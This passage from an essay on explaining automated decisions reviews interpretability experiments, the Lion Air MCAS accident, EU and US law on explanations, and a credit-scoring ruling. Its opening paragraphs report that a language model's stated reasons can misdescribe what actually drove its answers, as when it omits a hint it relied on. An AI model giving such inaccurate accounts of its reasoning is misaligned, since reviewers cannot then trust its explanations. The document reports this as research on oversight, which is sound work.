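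Claude 3.5 Haiku's schoolbook account of adding 36 and 59 also misdescribed what the model did, though it gave a correct method for checking the answer. In the experiments with hints, the stated reasons may be neither an accurate description nor a standard the model follows consistently. Suppose a model answers B to a chemistry question, then answers C when the question comes with a hint, citing a chemical principle and not mentioning the hint. If the principle supports C, it also did so before the hint was added, when the model answered B. A reviewer can still check the chemistry, but should not expect the model to apply the principle to the next question.

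This test is harsher than the follow-up studies with photographs. Participants in those studies could remember their reasons when they chose again, whereas the model answered the two versions of the question separately and had no record of its earlier reasoning. A fairer comparison would show the model the reason it had given and then present new cases to which that reason applied. An organisation that relies on a model for a series of decisions could run such a test on past files, and could include each stated rule in the instructions for later cases. The model might still break the rule, so the organisation would have to check its decisions and correct them where necessary.

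## Whether reviewers judge better when they can see inside the model

Showing reviewers a model's formula may not help them correct its mistakes, even when the formula is short. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which reports four experiments with 3,800 people. People who saw a short formula were better at predicting the model's output, but in three of the experiments they corrected one of the model's large mistakes less than people who did not see a formula.

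### Pricing apartments with the formula in view

The participants were members of the public who did small paid tasks online. They estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and its distance from the subway. One version of the model used only two of them:

price = $350,000 × (bathrooms) + $1,000 × (square feet) − $260,000

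Some participants saw this formula, and others saw only the two inputs and the resulting price. Two more groups had a version that used all eight facts, again with the formula either shown or hidden. After rounding, the two versions gave the same price for every apartment but one, so differences between these four groups came almost entirely from what they saw of the model. A fifth group had no model.

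In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then assessed twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what price the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated what the apartment had sold for.

People who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing the model's price, as expected, since they could calculate it. But on the ten ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-input version with its numbers hidden. Participants with a model were more accurate than those without one, but on average they would have been more accurate still if they had copied its answers.

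The last two apartments were odd ones that exposed a weakness in the formula, which adds $350,000 for each bathroom however few bedrooms there are. One was a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms. The two-input model priced it at $1,190,000, and it had sold for $649,000. The other was an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms and 726 square feet, for which the formula gives

$1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

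With one bathroom, the price would be $816,000. Participants who saw a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than those who did not. For the real apartment, this difference was not significant, but a later analysis found that the estimates of people who had seen a formula were further from the actual selling price. The group with no model did best on that apartment.

The other experiments varied the set-up:

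| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Did people who saw a formula correct the price of the three-bathroom apartment less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices were a tenth as high, closer to those in the rest of the country | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they met the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning about odd apartments | Yes without the warning; no significant difference with it |

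The invented apartment has no true price, so calling the smaller correction "worse" relies on the judgement that two extra bathrooms don't nearly double the value of a one-bedroom apartment, which seems a safe assumption.

### Why the formula may have hidden the mistake

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the numbers overloaded people, who then overlooked the odd layout. They also suspected that in the first two experiments, participants' final estimates shifted towards their guesses at the model's price, which were still on the screen. People who knew the formula had guessed a high price, like the model's, while the others had guessed lower, apparently because they assumed that the model would allow for the layout.

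The fourth experiment left out the guessing, and people who saw the formula still corrected the model less, so the guesses can't be the whole explanation. The difference disappeared when people saw a message about the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

This is good evidence that people had overlooked the layout, but weaker evidence that too much information was the reason. The formula in the fourth experiment contained only three numbers, and in the earlier experiments the number of inputs had no strong effect on whether people corrected mistakes. The formula may instead have made the price look reasonable. Seeing $1,050,000 for three bathrooms gives people a reason for a high total that they might otherwise have questioned. The warning would have helped under either explanation.

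These results fit poorly with Zerilli's account, in which an explanation that lets people predict a system's outputs helps them assess whether a decision was justified. The short two-input formula made the model easier to predict, but it did not make people better at recognising a bad output. To do that, they also needed their own estimate of what the apartment was worth.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking people for their own estimate first, flagging unusual cases, and hiding a model's internals until someone asks for them. An appeal officer could read an applicant's file and write down a provisional view before looking at the model. This may work less well for an officer who already knows the formula. In a pilot study, people who had been using the two-input formula gave first estimates close to the model's price before seeing it.

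The formula did help the researchers find the mistake. They noticed the large weight on bathrooms and designed the odd apartments around it, which they say would have been harder with a black box. They were looking for a fault in the model, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another. Seeing a model's parts may therefore help an auditor who tests the model more than an officer who has many cases to decide, and the officer may gain most from the auditor's warnings.

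### Whether a decision feels just

Binns and colleagues instead studied how explanations affect whether people see a decision as just. Participants read about cases in which a computer had, for example, refused someone a loan or a promotion, and rated their agreement with statements such as "The decision-making process was fair".

In one online study, 325 people each judged 12 cases, either with one style of explanation throughout or with no explanation. The style made little difference to their ratings. In another study, 65 people read about one person whom four lenders or insurers had turned down, each explaining its decision in a different style. This time, people rated the process as less fair when the company cited a similar past customer than when it stated what would have changed the result.

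Interviews with 19 other participants suggest why. One approved of a refusal that stated how much more income the applicant would have needed, because it gave him alternatives. The same participant objected to judging an applicant by comparing him with other people, since "he isn't the same person".

The ratings can't show whether a decision was just, because the cases were invented and there was no real decision process for participants to be right or wrong about. With a real model, a lender might improve its ratings by citing counterfactuals instead of past customers, without changing any decisions. People who said they understood a process also tended to call it fair (a correlation of 0.40), but the experiments on judges and recruiters showed that people's sense that they understand a decision is a poor guide to whether they do.

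Some complaints were about something other than explanations, such as one participant's objection that automated decisions involved "no sense of negotiation". Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *A cold, technical decision-maker*, held workshops with 60 people in four countries and introduced the term "negotiability" for the chance to go beyond formal criteria and work flexibly around a system. They also point out that transparency is often a means to another end, such as challenging a decision. An applicant who cannot challenge a refusal therefore gains little from learning the weights behind it.

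### Measuring an explanation by the decisions it improves

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose valuing an explanation by how much it improves decisions on a specified task. They define three quantities, which an invented example illustrates. Suppose 100 refused applicants appeal and 30 of the refusals were wrong. An officer who knew only these totals would do best to uphold every refusal, and would be right 70 times.

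- A perfect reasoner with the complete files would be right 90 times. The theoretical value of explanation is therefore 20, the most that better use of the files could add.
- Officers who read the files without an explanation are right 80 times. If nobody could improve on their verdicts without going back to the files, 10 correct decisions remain to be gained. This is the human-complementary value.
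- Officers who also receive an explanation are right 83 times. The behavioural value is 3.

A gain of 3 in 100 sounds small, but it is nearly a third of what was left to gain.

Guo and colleagues prove that if a model's input and output fully determine an explanation, the explanation adds nothing for a perfect reasoner who already has both. Such explanations help only because people miss or misuse information they already have.

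The condition matters to a reviewer asking about the model itself. If two lenders' models gave the same applicant the same score for different reasons, the reviewer could not distinguish the models from the file and score alone, but could do so with evidence from inside them or with further queries.

Guo and colleagues applied their measures to earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that mattered most to a model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. Much of the benefit may therefore have had nothing to do with how the model worked. In another experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and no type of explanation changed their accuracy by more than 2 points. The explanations contained little useful information that people's own judgements had missed.

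Guo and colleagues also tested evidence from inside a network. They trained one language model on toxic online comments and another on harmless ones. A judge read a prompt and the text one of the models produced, and decided whether that model was trained on toxic comments. In some versions of the task, the judge also read descriptions of the most important internal features. Guo and colleagues extracted these features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool similar to the replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku's neurons.

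| Features described | Gain in the judge's accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

A perfect reasoner could have learned nearly everything it needed from three features, so the judge made poor use of the evidence.

The judge, however, was a language model, Qwen3-14B, which had also written the descriptions of the features. It might understand its own descriptions better than a human auditor would, or miss things that an experienced auditor would notice. Its instructions also differed between conditions, calling it a security analyst only when it was shown features. This is unlikely to explain the gains, because the judge with one feature also had the security-analyst instructions and did no better than the judge with none.

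*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) tests whether language models can replace people in experiments on explanations. In the human results it uses for comparison, people did worse with a model's prediction and a feature attribution than with no help on one dataset, but better on another. This shows why replacing people is difficult, since a substitute would have to reproduce their mistakes as well as their successes.

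### Experiments with professionals

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists made diagnoses with a model's predictions alone and with explanations added. Their accuracy, averaged over patients with and without melanoma, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% with the explanations. Accuracy improved for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. Some of the 20 may have been unlucky with their cases, but the average gain does not show that explanations help every doctor.

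Improved accuracy also doesn't prove doctors learned anything true about the model, as the random highlights showed. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a way to check this. Clinicians chose insulin doses with a model's advice, and in 10 cases the researchers secretly shuffled the explanation, matching each contribution to the wrong fact about the patient. If shuffled explanations help as much as real ones, the benefit doesn't come from knowing how the model reached its advice.

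Other studies don't settle whether internal evidence helps reviewers. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) gave skin-disease experts explanations based on concepts the model had detected, but only its second study, in which laypeople played Blackjack, included a group without explanations. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared formats of advice among 101 radiologists, but a language model wrote the explanations as text, and they may not reflect what caused the diagnosis.

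In all four experiments, the professionals made decisions with a model's advice. None tested whether seeing the model's parts changes how judges, appeal officers or auditors review decisions already made.

Explanations from outside a model have had some success with users. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared feature importance scores, counterfactuals that give a single value, and counterfactuals that give a range, such as the insurer's "700 miles or less a month". Compared with no explanation, only the ranges significantly improved both how well people understood the model and how much trust they showed in it.

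### From estimating a price to reviewing a decision

The apartment experiments assigned people to groups at random, so they give good evidence that showing a formula can change how well people use a model's output. They are weaker evidence about reviewers, because participants received a flat payment of $1.00 to $2.50, lost nothing if they were wrong, and did not have to justify their answers. Newer work has some of the same limits. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) studied parole decisions with 48 people from an online recruitment site, and a random number generator produced the explanations.

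Having to give reasons might make a reviewer examine a case more carefully and notice an unusual detail like the third bathroom. It might also tempt the reviewer to rely on the formula, since it provides a reason to copy into the decision. Professional knowledge should help, but a heavy caseload could leave an officer less time per case than the participants had.

The tasks also differ, because the participants only had to estimate an apartment's selling price. A reviewer may also have to decide whether the model used a ground that the law forbids, and they can check that directly in a formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues give this as a reason to want transparent models in courts.

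A closer test would give appeal officers past decisions with known faults, show half of the officers the model's formula, and require all of them to give written reasons. Some decisions would involve a forbidden input, and others an applicant with unusual circumstances that the model handles badly. On the present evidence, seeing the formula should help officers find the forbidden input but might make them more likely to miss the unusual circumstances. The test should also include sound decisions and count how many the officers overturn, since people in the apartment experiments often made good estimates worse by adjusting them.

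## An aircraft accident that only the system's design explains

Unlike an appeal officer, who decides whether one decision should stand, an accident investigator has to find out why a system failed so that it doesn't fail again. Günther and Kasirzadeh draw on accident investigation for their main objection to explaining automated decisions by human-style reasons. Their example is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018 (they give the year as 2017), killing all 189 people on board.

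### What the flight-control system did

The official account is the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected its handling at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air), so Boeing added a function called MCAS. When the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It was active only when the pilots were flying manually with the wing flaps retracted.

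Engineers wrote these rules, and no part of MCAS learned from data. MCAS is closer to an expert system than to a neural network, so the case can't show how much an investigator would learn by examining the weights of a model that has millions of them.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. On Flight 610 it used the left one. An engineer had replaced that sensor the day before, and the new one read about 21° higher than the right sensor.

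The pilots could stop an MCAS command by pressing switches that tilted the stabiliser back. If the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. It did so 21 times in just over five minutes, and the captain countered it each time. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short:

| Local time | MCAS lowered the nose for | Stabiliser setting afterwards | First officer then raised the nose for |
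|---|---|---|---|
| 6:31:00 | 8 seconds | 3.4 | 1 second |
| 6:31:15 | 3 seconds | 2.9 | 5 seconds in total |
| 6:31:27 | 8 seconds | 1.3 | 2 seconds |
| 6:31:43 | 4 seconds | 0.3 | 2 seconds |

Lower settings push the nose further down, and the setting before the first of these commands was 5.4. By the last command, the aircraft was falling at more than 10,000 feet a minute. The recording ended at 6:31:54.

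### One belief, many designs

From Dennett's intentional stance, MCAS pushed the nose down because it "believed" the nose was too high. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that it "decided" to crash the aircraft, which goes too far, since MCAS had no information about where the aircraft would end up. Without that addition, the explanation is accurate but useless to an investigator, because it leaves out that the belief came from a single sensor, that a second sensor disagreed, and that a different design could have compared the two.

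Günther and Kasirzadeh call their objection the argument from determination. A system's design determines its "beliefs", and many designs can produce the same one. Suppose that the true angle is 3°, the left sensor reads 24°, the right sensor reads 3°, and the threshold is 10°:

| Design | Angle it acts on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the left sensor only | 24° | Pushes the nose down |
| Averages the two sensors | 13.5° | Pushes the nose down |
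| Switches itself off if the sensors differ by more than 5° | None | Does nothing |

The first two designs both register the angle as too high, but they would behave differently on another flight. If the right sensor were faulty instead, the left-only design would work normally, but the averaging design would still push the nose down. An investigator who knew only that the system had registered the angle as too high could not predict this difference or say what to change.

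Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that we are more responsible for what algorithms do than for what other people do, because we choose an algorithm's design and can change it, but can't redesign a colleague's brain. They conclude that we should by default demand more transparency from algorithms. They accept that other considerations can override this default, for example when demanding transparency would prevent the use of a powerful but opaque model that could lead to a breakthrough.

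A defender of human-style reasons could describe the system's beliefs more fully by saying that MCAS believed the left sensor and never consulted the right one. Anyone can understand this explanation, and it identifies the weakness. But confirming it requires studying the design or simulating different readings from the two sensors. The explanation can be stated as a reason even though finding it required access to the system.

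KNKT learned why Boeing settled for one sensor from the company's safety assessment, something even the complete software would not show. Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS command as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", so it did not have to carry out its more rigorous failure analyses or give MCAS a second sensor. The simulator tests behind the rating moved the stabiliser by 0.6°, although MCAS could move it by up to 2.5° at low speed. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated commands, and judged them no worse than a single one because they assumed that pilots would fully correct each one.

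The rating mattered because a "major" failure may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, but a "hazardous" one must be rarer than once in 10 million. KNKT estimated that sensors on the 737 MAX had failed about once in a million hours, which would be acceptable for a major failure but too often for a hazardous one. The estimate is very rough because it rests on a single failure in a new fleet.

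The accident also had causes other than the design. According to *Benang kusut penyebab jatuhnya Lion Air JT 610*, a report by Indonesia's national news agency, ANTARA, KNKT identified nine contributing factors, and its chairman said the accident might not have happened if any one of them had been avoided. The evening before the accident, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor, switched off the motor that moves the stabiliser, and landed safely. The design explains why one bad sensor could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, but other facts explain why the sensor was bad and why the accident crew did not stop MCAS. One of these is that neither the flight manual nor pilots' training mentioned MCAS.

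### Swearing without meaning to

Zerilli and colleagues claim that nobody has ever required human decision-makers to explain themselves at the level of design. Günther and Kasirzadeh respond with the example of coprolalia, a symptom of some neurological disorders that makes people swear involuntarily. A patient with coprolalia doesn't swear because she wants to insult people. Assuming that she does would predict her behaviour, but it would predict nothing that the diagnosis does not. We therefore explain her swearing by the disorder and not by her reasons.

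Günther and Kasirzadeh reply that people and machines still differ in practice, even though mechanism now matters for both, which might seem to restore a single standard. Engineers can usually examine an algorithm's design, but neuroscientists cannot yet trace in detail how a brain's wiring produces a person's intentions.

The comparison shows that reasons are the wrong explanation for behaviour that isn't guided by reasons. MCAS is different because the software responded to its input as its engineers intended, and only the sensor was faulty. A closer human parallel is a driver who turns the wrong way because somebody has twisted a road sign. Her reason for turning is genuine and explains what she did, but the people responsible for the road still need to know why the sign was wrong and why there was only one.

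### Features that match no belief

Günther and Kasirzadeh's second argument does not depend on a malfunction. They imagine a neural network that detects dogs in pictures using 1,200 inputs, each describing the colour of a pixel. One of the quantities it calculates along the way is

x₁⁷ × (1 ÷ x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

Anyone can calculate that four inputs of 2, 2, 3 and 8 give 128 × ⅛ × 3 × 2 = 96, but nobody can say what that result indicates about the picture. Günther and Kasirzadeh call a network whose decisions depend on such quantities a proper black box, meaning that people cannot access the reasons for its decisions even when it works well.

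They argue that a counterfactual explanation would not help. Dennett allows us to attribute a belief only if doing so helps with prediction. It may be true that the network would have seen a dog in one picture if the second pixel had been blue, but this does not predict the network's behaviour, because that pixel makes no difference in other pictures. They also reject approximate explanations, because nobody can check whether an approximation captures the quantity without knowing what the quantity means.

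The argument generalises too quickly from one unreadable quantity to the whole network. On Zerilli's account, we can attribute a belief to a system if doing so makes its behaviour easier to predict, even if the belief matches no part inside the system. "Snow indicates a wolf" was a good explanation of the network that confused wolves with huskies, whether or not any single neuron stood for snow. Anyone can test that explanation on new pictures without translating the network's arithmetic. To show that no reason-like explanation exists, Günther and Kasirzadeh would have to show that no short description predicts what the network does. That may be true of some networks, but an odd-looking formula is not enough to establish it.

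Later research on readable features weakens the argument further. As the preeclampsia case showed, a network whose individual neurons are mostly unreadable may still have readable features spread across many of them. A quantity may seem meaningless only because researchers have divided the network into the wrong parts. But the search for such features often fails, so asking whether a particular output has a readable explanation makes more sense than asking whether a network is a proper black box. Günther and Kasirzadeh partly anticipate this. They call such networks "ineliminably" opaque, but add that explainable AI is in its infancy and that their conclusion holds until better methods arrive.

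For proper black boxes, they recommend falling back on design-level explanations. If such a network refused someone a loan, this kind of explanation would do little for them, because it would consist largely of formulas like the one above. It might include useful facts about the training data and the lender's tests, but not the grounds for the refusal. If explanations in terms of reasons or parts can't supply those grounds either, the lender has a good argument for using a different model.

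### Zerilli's conditions for a deeper explanation

Zerilli accepts that a reviewer sometimes needs a design-level explanation, for instance when a reason-like explanation does not predict reliably or relies on a correlation that existing knowledge cannot explain. He says the same of very simple systems. He treats malfunctions as "a different consideration entirely", because people who investigate them want to control or improve the system.

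MCAS meets the first condition, because predicting when it acted requires knowing the rule about flaps. The crew extended the flaps soon after MCAS first acted, and the long series of commands began only when they retracted them again nearly three minutes later. The explanation "it believed the nose was too high" would instead predict commands throughout the flight, since the false reading lasted from the take-off run to the end of the recording.

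MCAS also meets the condition about simplicity. Zerilli suggests, only as a rule of thumb, that the less a system's workings resemble a decision, the deeper the explanation we should expect, except when little is at stake, as with a coin toss. MCAS compared a few readings with a threshold, which bears little resemblance to deliberation. Oddly, the rule means we should expect the most detail about systems that are already easy to understand, and less about complex ones whose mistakes are harder to foresee.

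These conditions let Zerilli accept nearly everything in the Lion Air case and keep his position. He can add that finding a fault and justifying a decision to the person it affects are different tasks. KNKT similarly limits its own work, stating that it investigates only to improve safety, that its reports do not imply blame or liability, and that they may mislead anyone who uses them for another purpose.

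The crash even supports him in one respect. We can judge that the last MCAS command was wrong without knowing how many sensors the system used, as long as we know that it registered the angle of attack as too high when it was not.

### When a faulty decision harms someone

The two tasks meet in a less extreme case. Suppose a car insurer's tracking device has a faulty clock, which records 9 a.m. trips as 9 p.m. trips. The insurer tells a customer that she does not qualify for its cheapest tier because she makes 40% of her trips at night. This explanation is short, resembles a human reason, and correctly predicts what the insurer will charge. The customer works during the day, so she knows the figure is wrong and can appeal without understanding the device.

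To win, however, she may have to persuade an officer to trust her memory over an electronic log. Evidence about the clock would settle the matter. If she wanted compensation for months of higher premiums, she might also have to show that the insurer was careless in designing or testing the device. She therefore needs the same facts as the engineer who repairs the fault.

Without those facts, she could also win and be overcharged again the next month. Similarly, the captain of Flight 610 corrected each command without removing its cause. The fault remained after the accident, and less than five months later a 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia. Investigators again attributed the loss of control to a wrong angle-of-attack reading from a single source, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*.

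Engineers in turn depend on what the people affected can tell them. After the flight the evening before the crash, the captain reported disagreements in the airspeed and altitude readings and a pressure warning light. He did not report that a stall warning had shaken his control column throughout the flight, or that he had switched off the stabiliser's motor. KNKT attributes these omissions to his incomplete understanding of how the problems were connected. An alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would have pointed to the cause, but Boeing's software displayed it only for airlines that had bought an optional indicator, and Lion Air had not. The aircraft left the next morning with the faulty sensor still installed.

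It would probably have helped the captain to be told in one sentence that when the flaps are up and one sensor reads too high, the aircraft will keep pushing its nose down. He did not need the source code. The sentence describes the design, but it is also short and predictive, so it meets Zerilli's conditions for a justifying explanation. The insurer's customer could likewise use a sentence about the clock. These cases suggest that when a fault has harmed someone, an explanation can help with both the repair and the complaint if it identifies the part that failed and the effects of the failure.

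## A refused phone contract and what the law requires to be explained

The overcharged insurance customer would need a legal right to get the facts about the clock from the company. In the European Union, an important case about such a right began with a mobile phone contract that cost €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused the contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she could not be relied on to pay. CK asked how the agency had reached its assessment, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which ruled in February 2025.

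### "Equal weighting"

The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, although the operator had refused her because of poor credit standing. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) describes her years of trying to learn more. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain, and the agency went to court, claiming a trade secret. In 2019 a federal court found that the agency had broken the law by neither explaining the score nor giving adequate reasons for not doing so. The agency still gave her no further information, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that she had been told enough. CK challenged that decision before the Administrative Court in Vienna.

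An invented example shows how little "equal weighting" explains. Suppose an agency gives a person's age, sex and address a value from 0 to 100 each, averages the three, and passes anyone who reaches 60. A woman gets 70 for age, 80 for sex and 15 for address, so she scores 55 and fails. If the agency valued her address at 90 instead, she would score 80 and pass, even though it would still weight the three values equally.

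The Vienna court appointed an expert to say what CK needed. The expert's list included the data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. Together, these items are a complete decompositional explanation. In the invented example, they would reveal the 15 and show which other addresses share it. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores calculated by the same rule during the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could test the explanation against other people's results.

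The Vienna court then asked the CJEU what information the law entitled CK to, whether she had to be able to verify it, and what should happen if it included trade secrets or other people's data.

### The procedure and principles actually applied

The case depended on two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

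The phone operator refused CK, but the agency still owed her the information. The CJEU had held in an earlier case, about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract, as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. Without that ruling, an agency could say that it only calculates scores, and its client could say that it knows nothing about the calculation.

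The word "explanation" appears in neither article, only in the regulation's non-binding preamble. Lawyers had long disputed whether the GDPR created a right to one, and the CJEU held that it does. The judges compared the regulation's language versions, in which "meaningful" variously suggests useful, relevant, important or intelligible, and decided that the information should be all of these. Where the English version has "logic", the Czech and Polish versions use words that translate as "procedure" and "principles". The judges also considered the purpose of the information, reasoning that people cannot effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it.

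CK was therefore entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The CJEU held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough to meet this duty. A company also cannot avoid the duty by pointing out that its system is complicated. The agency also had to explain why the score it sent CK differed from the result that led to her refusal.

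For profiling like CK's, the judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. In the invented example, the agency could tell the woman that she would have passed if it had valued her address at 30 or more, and name the areas that get such a value. She would learn that her address was the reason she failed, which she could not have guessed from "equal weighting".

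The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list, and it left the Vienna court to decide what the agency had to provide. It added that CK could use a different part of Article 15, which gives people access to their data, to check whether the agency had the right data about her. An agency that has the wrong address for someone must therefore reveal it, even if nobody can explain the score.

### Showing the formula to a judge

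A concise explanation is easy to understand but hard to verify. CK had already received one score that contradicted her treatment, so she had good reason to doubt the next explanation too. The CJEU partly addressed this problem in its discussion of trade secrets. If a company considers the information a trade secret, or if the information includes other people's data, the company must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests involved and decides how much the individual may see.

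Austrian law generally excluded access when it would endanger a business secret. The CJEU held that this was incompatible with the GDPR, because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case. The CJEU did not decide whether the agency's formula was a trade secret.

A judge may therefore read the formula while the customer reads a short account of it. In Eric Loomis's case, not even the judge could read it. But the duty to hand over the information arises when a company claims that it is protected. A company that sends a tidy but false explanation and claims no secret might never have to show anyone the formula, unless the customer becomes suspicious and complains. CK was suspicious because of an obvious contradiction, which most false explanations would not contain.

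### How far the ruling supports reason-like explanations

The ruling is in line with Zerilli and colleagues' view that describing a system's architecture is the wrong way to explain a decision to the person it affects. The CJEU considered a formula too complex to serve as an explanation, and the kind of statement it suggested closely resembles the insurer's "sensitivity" style, which Zerilli and colleagues favoured. The court also required explanations to be concise, which matches Zerilli's later condition that they be short.

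To describe the principle "actually applied", an explanation must do more than resemble human reasons. A loan officer who refuses an applicant because of their clothes but cites missed payments has given an ordinary human reason without describing the principle applied. The program that writes a sound argument for another program's recommendation would fail for the same reason, at least if its argument were the only explanation. Górski's justification from the facts and the relevant legal provisions would also fail, unless the system had relied on them.

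Zerilli's condition that an explanation must predict the system's behaviour partly meets this requirement. But Zerilli also thought that an explanation citing race could be valuable if it accurately predicted the scores of a model that ignores race. That explanation would not satisfy the CJEU, because the model never applied race as a principle.

The ruling's suggestion about varying the data does not fit this requirement well. Suppose a second agency rejects everyone from the woman's district, without averaging anything. Both agencies could truthfully tell her that she would have passed with a different address. At the first agency, a higher value for her age would also have helped, while at the second only her address mattered. A single counterfactual therefore does not show which of these principles the system applied. The judges said only that a national court "could" find such information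 sufficient, and a careful court would probably want several counterfactuals or a sentence about the rule.

The ruling requires less in one respect, because an agency could meet it by explaining clearly that people from certain districts lose points, without showing that those people pay their phone bills less often. CK would then know what to dispute, but would have to find the evidence elsewhere.

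### Principal reasons in American lending

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a refused applicant is entitled to a statement of the principal reasons, which must be specific. The lender cannot just cite its internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary on the regulation advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, but the lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

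The American duty therefore resembles the European one in requiring true reasons, but a letter giving "length of employment" as a reason would satisfy it without telling the applicant how long they needed to have been employed.

Selecting the principal reasons is also less simple than it sounds. The commentary accepts more than one method. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just qualified, or below all applicants. These invented points show how much can depend on the choice:

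| | Income | Length of employment | Missed payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refused applicant | 20 | 10 | 15 | 45 |
| Average of those who just qualified | 22 | 18 | 20 | 60 |
| Average of all applicants | 35 | 15 | 28 | 78 |

Compared with applicants who barely qualified, the applicant lost the most points on length of employment (8), so the letter would name that first. Compared with all applicants, income comes first (15 points) and length of employment last (5 points). The lender could lawfully send either letter, and its formula is the same in both cases. As with Shapley values, the "main" reason depends on a comparison the recipient may not know about.

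Complex models make it harder to select which reasons to give. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, said that lenders must give specific reasons even if their model is too complicated for them to understand. In a 2023 circular, the CFPB also warned lenders not to choose the closest item on a sample form if it did not reflect the real reason.

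The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, among 67 documents that the agency withdrew together. The National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* notes that the agency did not dispute the content of any of them in its withdrawal notice. The agency cited a general policy against issuing guidance. Lenders still have a duty to give reasons, because the circulars only interpreted that duty. But the regulator no longer has a current statement that lenders cannot excuse themselves from it by claiming their model is too opaque to explain.

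### What the reasons take for granted

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan treat counterfactuals and American principal reasons as the same kind of explanation because both pick out a few features and withhold the rest. These explanations appeal to companies because they work for models of any complexity and don't require disclosing the model. Barocas and colleagues argue that the usefulness of such explanations depends on assumptions that are easy to miss.

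One assumption is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. An applicant who learns that her income is too low may take a better-paid job, but this reduces her length of employment to zero. Another assumption is that the lender can tell from its data which changes are comparable. It can calculate that 15,000 more in income and one fewer missed payment are equally unusual among its customers, but this does not make them equally difficult for a single parent with two jobs. A change may also affect parts of a person's life that the lender knows nothing about. CK could perhaps have improved her score by moving house, but it would be absurd to do so for a €10 phone contract.

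Other assumptions concern the model. The lender may have replaced it by the time the applicant has saved the recommended amount. If approval does not rise steadily with income, an applicant who was told to earn 50,000 and now earns 60,000 may still be refused. Many lenders also set an interest rate, so an applicant who makes the suggested change may get a loan on terms she can't afford.

These problems matter most to someone who wants to know what to do next, and much less to someone contesting the decision, which is the use the CJEU had in mind. An applicant can't use "You would have passed as a man" as advice, but it is excellent evidence for a discrimination claim. A company that selects only changes the applicant can make would leave it out, even if it meant well.

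Barocas and colleagues are especially concerned about this power of selection. A refusal usually has many true counterfactuals, and the company decides which to reveal. To choose helpfully, it would have to learn a lot about the applicant's circumstances and preferences, which she may not want to share. It could instead reveal many counterfactuals and let her choose, but with enough of them an outsider could reconstruct the model the company wanted to keep secret. Under the CJEU's ruling, a court can at least look at what the company left out. An American refusal letter comes with no comparable procedure, so the applicant would normally have to sue.

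### Article 86 of the AI Act

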